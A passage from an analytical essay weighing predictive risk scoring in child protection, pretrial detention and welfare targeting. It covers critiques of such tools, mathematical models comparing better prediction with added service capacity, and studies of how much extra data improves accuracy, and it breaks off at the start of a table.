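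Supporters of the tools can reply that a screener must decide about a call today, while housing reform takes years. Even Wang and colleagues, who are critical of prediction, leave structural objections out of their case because the officials who deploy tools can't act on them. A county director, for example, can choose how the county screens calls but can't end poverty. Scoring can also accompany larger reforms. New Jersey introduced its pretrial tool as part of an effort to rely less on cash bail, although Liu and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reform movement.

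The claim that scores protect the status quo has some support. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and reports that they used scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews do not show that voters or legislators lose interest in reform as a result. Some events suggest the opposite. Californians voted down a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessment, and advocacy groups had campaigned against it partly because of bias in the tools. Wang and colleagues credit the journalists who investigated COMPAS with giving people a new way to understand structural racism in the courts.

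Inquest's *Our Evidence-Based Obsession* gives a more radical answer, that reform shouldn't wait for this kind of evidence. It reports that US prison populations fell by an average of 2.7% a year between 2009 and 2022, a pace that would not return the incarceration rate to its 1972 level until 2069. Trials of reforms take years, and researchers depend on police and prison agencies for data, which those agencies can refuse to give to critics. Nobody had to prove that mass incarceration worked before creating it, so the essay questions why anyone should have to prove the case for ending it. The moral argument is coherent, since someone who thinks it wrong to cage people doesn't need a study to justify that view. But it gives no reason to expect that a particular reform will help the people it is for. Supporters of predictive tools could also use the same argument to adopt them without trials,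 on the grounds that children can't wait.

The replies do not refute the simplest part of the critique, which is that predictive scores don't add treatment places or affordable flats, or change what legally counts as neglect. Better sorting might still help within those limits, and researchers can use mathematical models to compare that benefit with the benefit of adding places. The claim that predictive tools delay larger reforms is plausible but poorly tested.

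### Asking what would help

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, object to the question that the tools answer. They don't want courts to stop using data. They want courts to use it for diagnosis:

1. When the state intervenes in someone's life, it should try to reduce the risk and not just manage it. (Moral)
2. A model can predict an event well without identifying anything that causes it. (A fact about statistics)
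3. Strong predictors are often facts that nobody can change, such as age and past arrests. (Empirical)
4. So agencies should use data to find out what lowers risk, instead of predicting who is risky.

The history of court tools shows how the two aims can conflict. In the 1920s, professionals used structured assessments to choose treatment for offenders. Faith in rehabilitation collapsed in the 1970s, and designers turned to regression models based on fixed facts such as criminal history. Staff could use these models to identify risky people, but the models offered little guidance on what to do with them except lock them up. From the 1980s, designers added things that can change, such as employment and drug use. Many of these were weaker predictors, but designers accepted that because staff could try to change them. They kept the regression methods, though, which can't show whether unemployment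 causes reoffending or merely accompanies it. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to find possible causes and causal methods to test them.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues reply that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast, not an explanation of what causes rain, because they already know that an umbrella will keep them dry. The researchers' main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. If Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, operated on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest 10%, it would avert 10,512 futile operations.

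Wang and colleagues answer that this would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. They add that survivors differ in how much they gain from a new hip, which a mortality model doesn't predict. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how bad the wait is, so the prediction helps but isn't enough to decide. Child protection fits the umbrella case even less well, because nobody knows in advance what an investigation will do for a given family.

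Another reply is that agencies must ration scarce help somehow. If a programme has 40 places and 400 families want one, an agency that doesn't rank them by risk must still choose in some other way. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest two alternatives. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt it would suit decisions such as bail. The other is a set of broad categories, like those US states used for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Age groups reflected risk, health workers went early partly in recognition of the danger they had faced, and the public could understand and debate the order. But such categories often have vague goals, officials rarely test them, and well-organised groups can lobby for a place near the front.

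Liu and colleagues, who include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, take a middle position. They would keep prediction where it leads to better decisions, but they want agencies to state a *theory of change*, an account of how the prediction will change decisions and how those decisions will change outcomes. A school might write that its model will flag 200 pupils, that counsellors will meet each of them weekly, and that the meetings will keep pupils enrolled. If the counsellors have time for only 50, the school can see that the plan won't work before trying it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, add that agencies should consider helping everyone, increasing resources or redesigning the help.

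The argument for asking what helps still holds after these replies, but it doesn't make prediction useless. An agency may need to know both who is in danger and what would reduce that danger. People with very different politics can accept the argument because the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause is statistical.

### When helpful records become police records

Even a tool that worked perfectly would leave one objection standing:

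1. Records that a service collects to help people usually outlast the purpose for which it collected them. (Empirical)
2. Other agencies, or later governments, can use them to find and punish the same people. (Empirical)
3. Whoever collects records shares responsibility for harms of this kind that they could foresee. (Moral)
4. So the risk of reuse counts against data expansion, however well the resulting tool works.

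Glaberson gives the example of Maryland, where advocates won a hard campaign to make driver's licences available regardless of immigration status, and thousands of people benefited. Years later, researchers at her centre found that federal immigration authorities were using the state's licence records to locate people for deportation, against the wishes of the people who made the policy. She concludes that "all data has the potential to become police data".

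Predictions can also be used for purposes other than the intended one. Chicago had a list of people who, according to a model, were likely to be involved in violence. Liu and colleagues note that its original researchers intended it for social services, but the police used it more for arrests than for support.

One reply is that the Maryland records had nothing to do with prediction. Any government database carries the same danger, and few people would conclude that the state should have refused the licences. Law can also limit reuse, as European data protection rules do by tying data to a stated purpose and restricting how much an agency may collect. Keeping records separate also has a drawback. FREOPP expresses the supporters' view that "a system cannot protect what it cannot see".

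These replies show that the risk of reuse should be weighed against a plan's benefits but is not enough on its own to rule the plan out. Nobody can estimate that risk well, because it depends on the law and on who governs next, but it is greater for some plans than for others. A model that runs on an agency's own files adds little beyond the score itself, while a warehouse that links health, benefit and jail records gives any later user a much fuller picture of each person. The licences also gave people something valuable in return for their data, whereas a family whose treatment records are used to calculate a hotline score may get nothing.

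### Seven flaws and the burden of proof

Wang and colleagues make the broadest case against the tools without relying on the structural critique. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and to make decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition excludes software that applies existing benefit rules and models used to send police to particular areas. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. Developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undercut those promises.

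| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention versus prediction | A good prediction need not lead to a good decision | Extra support does little for a student who will leave because of a move to another city |
| Target-construct mismatch | The proxy outcome differs from what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Distribution shift | The tool scores people unlike those in its training data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a court tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
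| Limits to prediction | Some events depend on chance or on facts that nobody records | A spur-of-the-moment crime |
| Disparate performance | Errors fall unevenly on different groups | If base rates differ, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for two groups cannot also give them equal error rates |
| Lack of contestability | People cannot challenge a score that they cannot see or understand | Explanations and appeals use up the staff time that the tool was supposed to save |
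| Goodhart's law | People adapt their behaviour to the measure | COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal |

They checked each tool for each flaw and found at least some evidence in all 56 cases. In 34 of these, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because the developer disclosed little. They picked the eight tools for their importance and documentation, so the result can't establish that every future tool will share the flaws. They expect this because each flaw arises from a step that every such project involves, such as choosing an outcome or finding training data.

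Wang and colleagues conclude from this that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers and agencies should have to justify each use. At present, outside groups must show harm separately for each tool. Wang and colleagues think this is backwards, because power over people always needs a justification and the public accepted these tools based on promises that are often not met. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer. The presumption against a tool is weaker when people can go elsewhere or when the tool offers an opportunity instead of a burden. A flawed tool may also be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

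That last condition leaves room for the supporters' best reply, that human decisions are also biased and are harder to inspect. An auditor can run a formula on a thousand old cases, but can't do the same with a caseworker who has since left. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is noisy, costly and often arbitrary. On race, both sides can cite Cheng and colleagues' research on Allegheny. Wang and colleagues stress its finding that the tool's own recommendations were more racially unequal than earlier decisions. *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*, from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, also reports its finding that workers using the tool made less unequal decisions than either the workers or the tool alone. Deciding whether to use a tool therefore requires comparing the whole decision process with and without the score, not just listing the tool's flaws.

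The harm done by a biased score also depends on whether investigations help families or burden them. An ethical analysis commissioned for the Allegheny tool conceded that biased data would make Black children appear to be at higher risk, but found this less troubling because a high score leads to "positive intervention". Glaberson regards that as a value judgement presented as reassurance, but it also assumes that investigations usually help families. If they do, a mistaken high score wastes some staff time and may even do some good. If investigations usually frighten families and achieve little, mistaken high scores are harmful, and they harm Black families more often.

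Who should carry the burden of proof is a moral question about who should bear the consequences of not knowing. Wang and colleagues' answer is persuasive where the state acts on people who can't refuse, especially as Raji and colleagues describe the evidence that such systems improve outcomes as "slim or inconsistent at best". Some supporters of predictive tools should welcome that answer too, since the centre that published Rau Brodsky's report complains that child protection has "extraordinary authority" and too little transparency. But a fair rule would also apply to questionnaires and unaided judgement, since agencies have rarely had to show that those work either. Such a rule would require ACF's ten grant projects to include a comparison group, which is currently optional.

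## Mathematical models of when prediction helps less than added capacity

A public agency with money for reform can spend it on better predictions, or on more caseworkers, treatment places or tutors. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this choice, most of them since 2023. A county can use such a model to compare how many more struggling families it would find with more accurate risk scores or with extra visits, and to see which assumptions the answer depends on. It would need other evidence to learn whether its investigations help anyone.

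### When a prediction is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, gave the case for prediction its standard form. Let X₀ be a decision, Y the outcome that matters, and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct payoff from the decision with Y held fixed. Its size depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term is the amount by which the decision changes Y, multiplied by the value of that change. Estimating it requires knowing how the decision affects Y.

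In the umbrella example, the second term is zero because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. In the rain dance example, the first term is zero because dancing in a drought has no value unless it brings rain. Prediction alone is therefore enough when the decision doesn't change the predicted outcome and the decision-maker already knows what the decision is worth at each level of that outcome.

These conditions are demanding. In their study of hip and knee replacements, Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month after surgery, which the operation may have caused. They also used signs such as earlier doctor's visits for joint pain to check whether the patients most likely to die had more to gain from a new joint, and found no significant difference.

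Bail comes closer to meeting these conditions than child protection does. A judge knows that a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so the main unknown is what the defendant would do if released. But people who are detained can also lose their jobs or homes, which a forecast of missed hearings doesn't measure.

### Finding the people who are worst off

Agencies often use scores for a narrower job, which is to find the people in most difficulty so that staff can look into their situation. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, modelled this job. In the simplest version, people's outcomes and the agency's predictions both follow a bell curve, and the agency screens the people with the worst predictions. The share of the worst-off whom it finds is

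V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

The symbols mean the following:

- α is the screening capacity, the share of the population that the agency can examine.
- β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off.
- Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of people below it. For 20% it is −0.84.
- ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, and ρ² equals R².
- Φ₂ is the chance that a person falls below both cut-offs at once, meaning that the person is worst-off and the agency screens them.

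Dividing by β turns a share of the whole population into a share of the worst-off.

Suppose a county has 10,000 families and wants to find the 2,000 in most difficulty. It can make 2,000 visits, and its model has an R² of 0.20. Both cut-offs are −0.84, and ρ is √0.20, or about 0.447. Φ₂ is then 0.0812, and dividing it by 0.20, the share of families the county wants to find, gives 0.406. The county finds 812 of the 2,000 families, about twice as many as it would by choosing at random.

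The county could now make 1,000 more visits or try to improve the model:

| Option | Share of worst-off found | Families found | Visits to other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 visits, R² of 0.20 | 40.6% | 812 | 1,188 |
| 3,000 visits, R² of 0.20 | 54.3% | 1,086 | 1,914 |
| 2,000 visits, R² of 0.30 | 46.4% | 928 | 1,072 |
| 2,000 visits, R² of 0.40 | 51.7% | 1,034 | 966 |

Raising capacity by ten percentage points finds 274 more families, while raising R² by 0.10 finds 116 more. Even doubling R² finds fewer additional families than the extra visits do.

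Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues summarise such comparisons with the *prediction-access ratio*, the gain in V from an increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R². Here it is 13.7 divided by 5.8, or about 2.4. If the two increases cost the same, a ratio above 1 means that adding capacity is the better investment.

Capacity matters so much because it limits what any model can do. An agency that wants to find the worst-off 5% of a population but can screen only 1% of it will miss at least four in five of them, even with perfect predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio of the gain from added capacity to the gain from better prediction becomes very large when capacity is very small compared with need. They also show that, for small improvements, this ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50%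 of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group.

The exceptions are at the two ends of the R² range, which is why they call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". If R² is close to zero, the agency is choosing almost at random, and a little information helps a great deal. If R² is close to 1 and capacity exactly matches need, removing the last few errors also helps a lot. Few social programmes are close to the second case.

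### German jobseekers

Real records don't follow exact bell curves, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues repeated the exercise with German employment data covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and used it to predict the length of spells that began in 2015. About 15% of spells lasted longer than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

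The model's R² was 0.15. An agency that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that screened 25% would have found 56%. To find at least three-quarters, it would have had to screen about 40%. That is roughly 25 percentage points more than the share of jobseekers who were long-term unemployed, and the gap was about the same whichever cutoff the researchers used to define long-term unemployment.

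They shrank all the model's errors by the same proportion until R² rose by 0.10, and compared the result with adding ten points of capacity. Capacity again did more over most of the range that an agency would consider. They then tried a much simpler model, a four-level decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the complex model, a gap that an agency could close by screening a few more people.

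This is good evidence that the pattern holds outside the bell-curve model, but it comes from a simulation on old records. V also measures only whether the agency finds people, so a jobseeker whom the agency finds and sends on a useless course still counts as a success.

### How costs can reverse the choice

Expanding capacity by a tenth of the population and improving prediction by a tenth of R² don't necessarily take equal effort. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore add a rule to expand capacity if the cost of that expansion, divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction, is less than the prediction-access ratio.

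If a visit in the example county costs $1,000, the extra 1,000 visits cost $1 million, or about $3,650 for each additional family found. If raising R² by 0.10 costs $600,000, each additional family found that way costs about $5,200, so the visits are the better buy. At $300,000, the cost per additional family is about $2,600, and improving the model is the better buy. The two options cost the same per additional family when the improvement costs roughly $420,000.

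Large jurisdictions also have more reason than small ones to invest in prediction. A state with ten times as many families as a small county would pay ten times as much for the same increase in visits per family, but linking its databases might cost only a little more. However, Perdomo (2023) points out in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* that the main way to improve a social prediction is to gather more facts about people, which reduces their privacy and costs the agency money.

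Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, use real prices to compare prediction with added capacity. They used a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives $100 to the households a model rates as poorest. The model needs a short survey of each household, which costs about $13 (both figures are adjusted for local prices). The planner can spend money on surveying more households or on paying more of them.

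Paying more households increased the number of poor households reached much more than surveying more households did, but it cost about eight times as much per household. At these prices, a typical programme that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% struck about the right balance between the two. With a larger budget, it should expand both together.

The researchers then changed only the measure of success, from the number of households below the poverty line to one that gives a dollar more weight the poorer its recipient is. Under the weights they chose, a small transfer is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. The planner should now spend much of the early budget on surveys, because telling the very poor from the fairly poor becomes valuable. Whether more data are worth buying can therefore depend on a moral judgement about how much priority to give the very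 poorest.

### Targeting whole schools and neighbourhoods

An agency often knows which schools or neighbourhoods are doing worst and can send help there without scoring anyone. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares this approach with predicting each person's welfare. In the paper's model, one planner pays for the predictions and spends the rest of the budget on the people with the lowest predicted welfare. The other spends the whole budget on the worst-off units, where local staff can leave out some of the people who are doing best.

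Suppose a city has $100,000 for tutoring and each place costs $1,000. If it spends $20,000 on prediction, it can tutor 80 pupils, and with perfect predictions all 80 will need it. If it instead spends all the money on 100 places at its most deprived school, where 85% of pupils need tutoring, it reaches 85 pupils who need it. But if half the pupils in every school need tutoring, those 100 places reach only 50 pupils who need it, so the city would help more of them by paying for prediction.

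Whether it is better to target whole units or individuals depends on inequality between units, because this determines how much a planner can infer about a pupil from the pupil's school. A small budget also favours targeting whole units, since the planner can limit help to the very worst-off ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with household incomes in real school districts, again assuming that prediction took 20% of the budget. Targeting districts did better among eight districts in greater Los Angeles and in a set from New York State, but individual targeting did better in Utah, where the districts were much more alike. Research by Perdomo and co-authors on Wisconsin's dropout warnings also points towards targeting whole schools.

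Two of the assumptions favor the unit-level planner. The first is that prediction costs a fifth of the budget, when it may cost far less if the agency already holds the records. The second is that staff can leave out the 30% of pupils who are doing best, as in the Los Angeles example, which is a form of individual targeting that the model treats as free.

In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) studied door-to-door visits to tell tenants in and around St. Louis about support that could prevent an eviction. Canvassers can visit every property in a neighbourhood where eviction risk is high, which saves travel, or visit only high-risk properties across a wider area. St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States, so it seems like an ideal place to target whole neighbourhoods.

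Individual targeting prevented more evictions than neighbourhood visits in almost every case. In St. Louis County, with a budget large enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods, it would have prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for neighbourhood visits. The exception combined a small budget, extremely high travel costs and a rule that canvassers must visit the riskiest properties first. These projections assume that a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30%, but the comparison is still informative because the same assumption applies to both strategies.

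The results differ from those for Los Angeles partly because eviction is rare. Even in a neighbourhood with many evictions, most properties have none, so canvassers who knock on every door waste most of their visits. In the city, about 8% of the properties that the model rated high-risk had an eviction in the period studied, compared with less than 1% of the rest. Low family income is far more common in a poor school district than eviction is in a poor neighbourhood, so targeting by place can work much better for school districts.

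### The cost of waiting for better data

Data also take time to collect, and the outcome a model is meant to predict can happen in the meantime. For example, a school might have ten pupils who each have a 50% chance of dropping out in any year, while hardly any others drop out. After two years of data on marks and absences, a model might identify such pupils with confidence, but on average only two or three of the ten would still be enrolled.

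Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) turned this into a general model in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. Each person has their own fixed chance of failing in each period, such as by dropping out or losing a home, and anyone who fails leaves the group. The planner sees one new signal per period about each person who remains. The estimate of each person's risk improves over time, but the ranking of those who remain can get worse, because the people at highest risk are the easiest to tell apart from everyone else and tend to leave first.

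For help that works perfectly and that the planner must hand out all at once, the researchers derive a limit on how long it makes sense to wait. They conclude that planners will rarely need to wait past the halfway point, and that high inequality or a large budget favours acting even sooner. Their formula supports this only over long periods, because it adds an allowance to the halfway point. If the budget covers a tenth of the population, the allowance is at least eight rounds of observation, so the formula doesn't rule out any date for a four-year high school that checks on its pupils once a year.

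Shirali and colleagues' simulations are more useful for short periods. They set the dropout risks to match a national study of US pupils that began in 1988, in which about 7% dropped out, and let the planner spread the help over time. With a larger budget, the best plan again gave more of the help early.

The argument applies when an agency holds back help until its data are good enough. It has less force against a state that builds a database while its services continue, though even then the money and staff time the database uses can't go to anything else. Waiting also does less damage if the harm can be undone, a possibility the model excludes.

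### Choosing well from rough estimates

The models discussed so far rank people or places by how badly off they are. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, rank groups by how much they would gain from help, which is closer to what a reformer wants to know. Suppose a government can run a programme in some of M groups, such as schools or counties, and wants to choose those with the largest treatment effects. The usual method is a trial large enough to estimate every group's effect to within a small error ε, which requires on the order of M/ε² participants.

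They prove that under fairly mild conditions the government can get within a fraction ε of the best possible total benefit with a number of participants proportional to M/ε. For 20 groups and an ε of 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 participants instead of 8,000. Fewer are needed because a rough estimate is enough to place a group on the correct side of the funding cut-off when its effect is far above or below it. If the effect is close to the cut-off, the government may choose wrongly, but it loses little because the groups it confuses would gain about the same.

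The proof requires the groups' effects to be reasonably spread out. Casacuberta and Hardt checked the result on data from five randomised trials in education, health, employment and economic development. They treated each full trial's estimates as the truth, drew smaller samples from the trial, and found nearly optimal choices with even fewer participants than the theory predicted.

This weakens one excuse for ranking by risk, that treatment effects are too hard to estimate. A modest trial could be enough to decide which ten of twenty counties should get a programme, but not which families within a county should, because with thousands of tiny groups the required sample becomes enormous again. The method also needs data from cases where help was assigned at random, which linked case files don't supply.

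Giving a benefit only to poor families can compromise their privacy, because anyone who sees a family receive it learns that the family is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, compared individual and group targeting of aid under *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. They found that the strictness of the limit had little influence on which strategy was best. Much as in the models without privacy limits, targeting whole groups was more efficient when budgets were small, data were expensive, average welfare was low, inequality was high and individuals were hard to predict.

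That is reassuring for agencies worried that privacy will make their programmes inefficient. But differential privacy limits only what leaks from the results. It does not control who holds the underlying files, so it does not prevent the danger Glaberson describes, in which another part of government obtains the records themselves.

### When a needless visit does harm

The case for capacity depends heavily on whether a programme harms people who don't need help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo assume that screening them does no harm. This is reasonable for the job counselling and poverty programmes they have in mind, where a needless appointment wastes an hour. The earlier model that introduced the prediction-access ratio covers goods such as vaccines, cash and tutoring, which benefit most of the people who get them. Perdomo warns that it doesn't apply where an intervention can also hurt.

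Child protection investigations can harm families. In the earlier example of a county with 10,000 families, let h be the harm done by each needless investigation, as a fraction of the good that comes from finding a family in real difficulty. With 1,000 extra visits, the county finds 274 more families in difficulty but needlessly investigates 726 others, for a net gain of 274 − 726h. If it instead raises R² by 0.10, it finds 116 more families in difficulty and avoids 116 needless investigations, for a net gain of 116 + 116h.

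If h is zero, adding capacity does far more good than improving the model. The two options are equal when h is about 0.19. Leaving costs aside, improving the model is the better option if a needless investigation does more than about a fifth as much harm as a well-aimed one does good. If h is above about 0.38, the extra visits do more harm than good overall. A county that worries about needless investigations could also use the better model to make fewer visits. With an R² of 0.30, it would find the original 812 families with about 1,660 visits instead of 2,000.

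Nobody has measured h for a typical county, and the good done by a well-targeted investigation is just as uncertain. But this calculation should make critics of predictive tools cautious about using the argument for capacity, because someone who believes that investigations are mostly harmful can't also use these models to recommend more of them. The argument is much stronger for services that families want and can refuse, such as childcare or drug treatment.

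Detention is the clearest case where prediction helps more than added capacity, because adding capacity means jailing more people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with those an algorithm would have made. They report that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime while significantly lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They add that such gains depend on specifying everything that counts in the payoff, and that has to include what detention does to people.

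Cost is the other weak point in the argument for adding capacity. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In each case they found large benefits at no net cost to the government, which they call a "free lunch". They conclude that far more research and careful evaluation would be worthwhile, not that governments should expand all these tools. If they are right about the costs, an agency may not have to choose between a better model and more staff.

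For an agency deciding how to spend its next dollar, better prediction is likely to be the better buy in these situations:

- **Its present choices are close to random.** This may describe a hotline where hurried staff work without any structured tool.
- **Accuracy is cheap and the service is expensive.** A large state with usable records and costly residential treatment would fit.
- **The people it wants to find are few and scattered.** Choosing the right neighbourhood or school then leaves most of the work undone.
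- **Mistakes injure the people it selects.** Detention fits, and so do investigations if they frighten families and rarely lead to useful help.

Even then, the agency needs better predictions, which more data may not supply. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues returned to German employment records and sorted the available information into five groups, from basic demographic facts to histories that an agency could obtain only by linking registries. Nearly all the predictive value came from jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency. The researchers leave open whether other kinds of information, such as interviews with the jobseekers, would add more.

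## Tests of how much accuracy additional data adds

"More data" can mean records on more people, more facts about each person, or a more accurate record of the outcome. A state has records on more people if it is larger or waits five years. An agency gets more facts about each person by linking its case files to health and benefit records. It gets a more accurate record of the outcome, called the *label* in machine learning, by counting hospital-treated injuries instead of foster care removals. These improvements differ in cost, and there is no reason to expect them to add equal accuracy.

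Comparing the child protection tools can't separate the effect of more cases from the effect of more variables. The Colorado trial county's model had more than six times as many cases as Allegheny's first version but fewer variables, and its AUC was higher, at 0.76 against 0.70. But Allegheny's second version reached 0.76 after its developers had dropped some kinds of record and added others. The counties also differ in their families and in how readily they remove children, and either difference can change an AUC. A cleaner test gives many researchers the same data, or gives one model different amounts of it.

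### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this kind, which took place in 2017. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed children born around 2000 in large US cities, many of them to unmarried parents. The study's staff interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited homes to test vocabulary and measure height and weight. By 2017 they had collected the data for age 15 but had not yet released them. Before the release, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and asked them to predict the same outcomes for other families.

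Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school marks and for material hardship in the household. It was about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9.

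The teams also made their mistakes on the same families, and the size of an error depended heavily on the family and little on the technique. The cases furthest from the average, such as children with unusually high or low marks and families that had been evicted, were the hardest to predict and are also the ones a public agency would most want to find.

A model with an R² of 0.05 can still be informative when the event it predicts is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6% of families in the training data had an eviction, compared with 21% for layoffs, which makes the R² values hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly identifies a fifth of families as having an 18% risk of eviction and the rest as having a 3% risk. Its R² is only about 0.06, but its AUC is about 0.71.

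That is a typical AUC for the tools that courts use. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a 2021 review of six pretrial instruments that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Deployed tools may therefore predict about as well as the models in the Challenge, and seem better largely because their accuracy is reported with a different measure.

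Court tools also reach these figures with few facts. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine, and their weights appear to come from regression. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because the usual inputs, such as age, charges and criminal history, contain few complicated patterns. A child protection model with several hundred variables has an AUC only slightly higher than that of the best pretrial tool, although AUCs for different events are only roughly comparable.

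### Why more records may not help

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possible explanations for the Challenge's results: social scientists understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families are too few for machine learning. If the third is right, governments might be able to predict these outcomes better, because they hold records on millions of people.

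Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). The preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), reports 114 interviews with 73 people and divides prediction error into two parts. *Learning error* arises because a model was trained on too few cases to find the real patterns. *Irreducible error* would remain even with the best possible use of the model's variables.

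Adding more people to a dataset reduces only the learning error. New variables can reduce the irreducible error, because it is irreducible only for a given set of variables. But data collected when a child is 9 can't include later events, such as the father losing his job when the child is 12. Extra variables can also increase the learning error, because a model with more variables and the same number of families is more likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

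In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues published a much larger test on the same families, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used over 15,000 variables to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, fitting up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They had to remove variables whose values hardly varied, because these created false correlations and made predictions worse. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

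The researchers also compared each winning model with a regression on one automatically selected variable. The winning models' median gain in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was 0.06. The gap was larger for height, where the complex model had an R² of 0.62 and the simple model, which used only the child's sex, had an R² of 0.33. Once the researchers added height at age 9, the simple model matched the complex one.

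Better outcome measures did seem to improve predictions a little. Outcomes that averaged several survey answers, such as a hardship scale built from 11 questions about hunger, eviction and unpaid bills, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers, but an agency that predicts one noisy event, such as whether a neighbour calls the hotline, cannot reduce noise this way.

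These results come from half the sample, about 2,100 families, and Cantrell and colleagues are careful about applying them to public agencies. Agencies have many more cases and often predict events weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. But they know less about each person, and they must base their predictions on data from a time when laws and services were different. The study avoided that difficulty because all its children were the same age at the same time.

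### National registers

Denmark and the Netherlands keep linked records on almost everyone, which is close to the limit of data expansion. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used Danish records on about six million people from 2008 to 2015, with daily detail on diagnoses, jobs, income and addresses. The researchers turned each person's records into a sequence of coded events and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on these sequences. The model, life2vec, predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

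On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the competing methods. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible after all. The score was a real improvement on a difficult task, but it is still far from perfect. The Danish data also included health records, which are unusually informative about death and which many welfare agencies can't use.

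The Dutch test is more useful because it compared a huge register with a small survey. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. Teams using the survey had 987 people with known outcomes to learn from, while teams using the register had about four million, with records of income, education, jobs, benefits, housing and family networks, many going back to 1995. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged people who did have a child with the share of new parents whom the model flagged. A perfect score is 1.

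| Prediction based on | Survey | Register |
|---|---|---|
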